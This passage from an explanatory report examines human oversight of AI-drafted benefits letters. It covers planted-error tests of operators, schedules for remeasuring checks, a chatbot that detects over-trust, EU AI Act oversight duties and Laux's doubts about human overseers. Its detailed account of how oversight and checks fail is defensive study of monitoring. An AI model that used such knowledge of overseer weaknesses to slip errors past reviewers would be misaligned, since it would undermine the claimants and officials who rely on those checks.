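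The checker estimated that producing and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. If the university made five times as much material and gave her no more time, she would have about six minutes for each set, but the label would look the same. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. The benefits office could include this in the label, as in "Compared with the rate table by a supervisor, October 3", and have the software remove the label when someone changes the draft or the table expires.

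### What to measure again, and when

Some events should trigger a new measurement immediately, because they can make the old figures wrong overnight. Gradual changes need a regular schedule.

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new model writes the drafts | Share of drafts that are wrong, each check's error rates, planted errors accepted |
| A new judge, rubric or threshold | That judge's error rates, and planted errors with its ticks and flags |
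| A changed rule or document register | The rule's results on a saved set of right and wrong drafts, and its coverage |
| More drafts or more flags per operator | Time per decision, sources opened, right drafts rejected |
| A new panel or label | All four measures, in a randomized comparison |
| Three months without any of these | A small round of planted errors, compared with the first month |

The planted errors in each quarterly round need to be as hard to spot as those in the first month, because easier ones could hide a decline in attention. Fifty errors a quarter would reveal only a large change, so the office should also track measures it can collect from every draft. If operators used to open a source for 50% of flagged drafts and now do so for 25%, the flags are losing their effect, even if there are too few planted errors to prove it.

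*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to detect misplaced trust while a person is working. It estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether she adopts its answers and partly from her own ratings. It then subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness and intervenes when the gap is too large. In 15 sessions, the chatbot corrected the answer in six cases of over-trust, which narrowed the gap each time. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

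The trustworthiness estimate is the weakest part of this method for an office that wants to copy it. It started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, and an observer then adjusted it by hand. An operator who rightly approves a run of good drafts could therefore appear to trust the system too much. Planted errors avoid this problem because the office knows which drafts are wrong.

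### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, analyzed the draft law, which required that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. The final law kept the provision on automation bias.

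The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include judging eligibility for public benefits, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. An assistant that only explains general rules to claimants might not count as high-risk.

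Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because operators could know all about the problem from a notice above every queue and still approve a quarter of the wrong AI answers. Laux finds little guidance in the draft on how to make oversight effective, and says that reading the draft as requiring empirical tests of oversight would go too far.

### Are human overseers worth having?

Laux doubts that human overseers are reliable, for two reasons. They may lack competence, because organizations tend to introduce an AI system where it already outperforms the people who then have to catch its mistakes. They may also have the wrong incentives, such as too little time, boredom, or a wish to please whoever pays for the audit. A bad overseer can be worse than none if the public trusts the system more because a person is supposed to be watching it.

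The LSAT results support the doubt about competence, since people with advice did worse than the advice alone. But those participants had no source to consult and couldn't ask anyone. The benefits operator has the manuals and the claimant's file, so she may have information that the model didn't receive. If she accepts 24% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of right ones, then in 1,000 drafts with 100 errors she stops 76 wrong letters and holds up 45 right ones. Her review is clearly worthwhile at those rates. If she accepted 90% of the wrong drafts, she would stop only 10 and still hold up 45 right ones, and the office might do better to have her improve the documents instead.

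Laux lists reasons for keeping a person involved that don't depend on catching errors, including accountability, legitimacy and the dignity of the people affected. A claimant who loses benefits, for example, can reasonably want a named official to answer for the decision. But an official who approved the letter without reading it can't explain the decision, so these values also depend on a real review.

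Laux wants organizations to keep oversight but design it on the assumption that overseers will fail. One of his six principles is that an institution should justify its oversight with evidence, including tests of how overseers behave. A planted-error test would supply that evidence for the benefits office. Another principle is to rotate auditors so that they don't become dependent on the company they audit, though Laux admits that rotation can leave them with less experience with the system.

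He also recommends collective decisions. But two operators, like two model judges, will probably miss some of the same errors, and someone who sees a colleague's approval may read less carefully. The office can measure this too by sending some planted errors to two people and hiding the first decision from the second.
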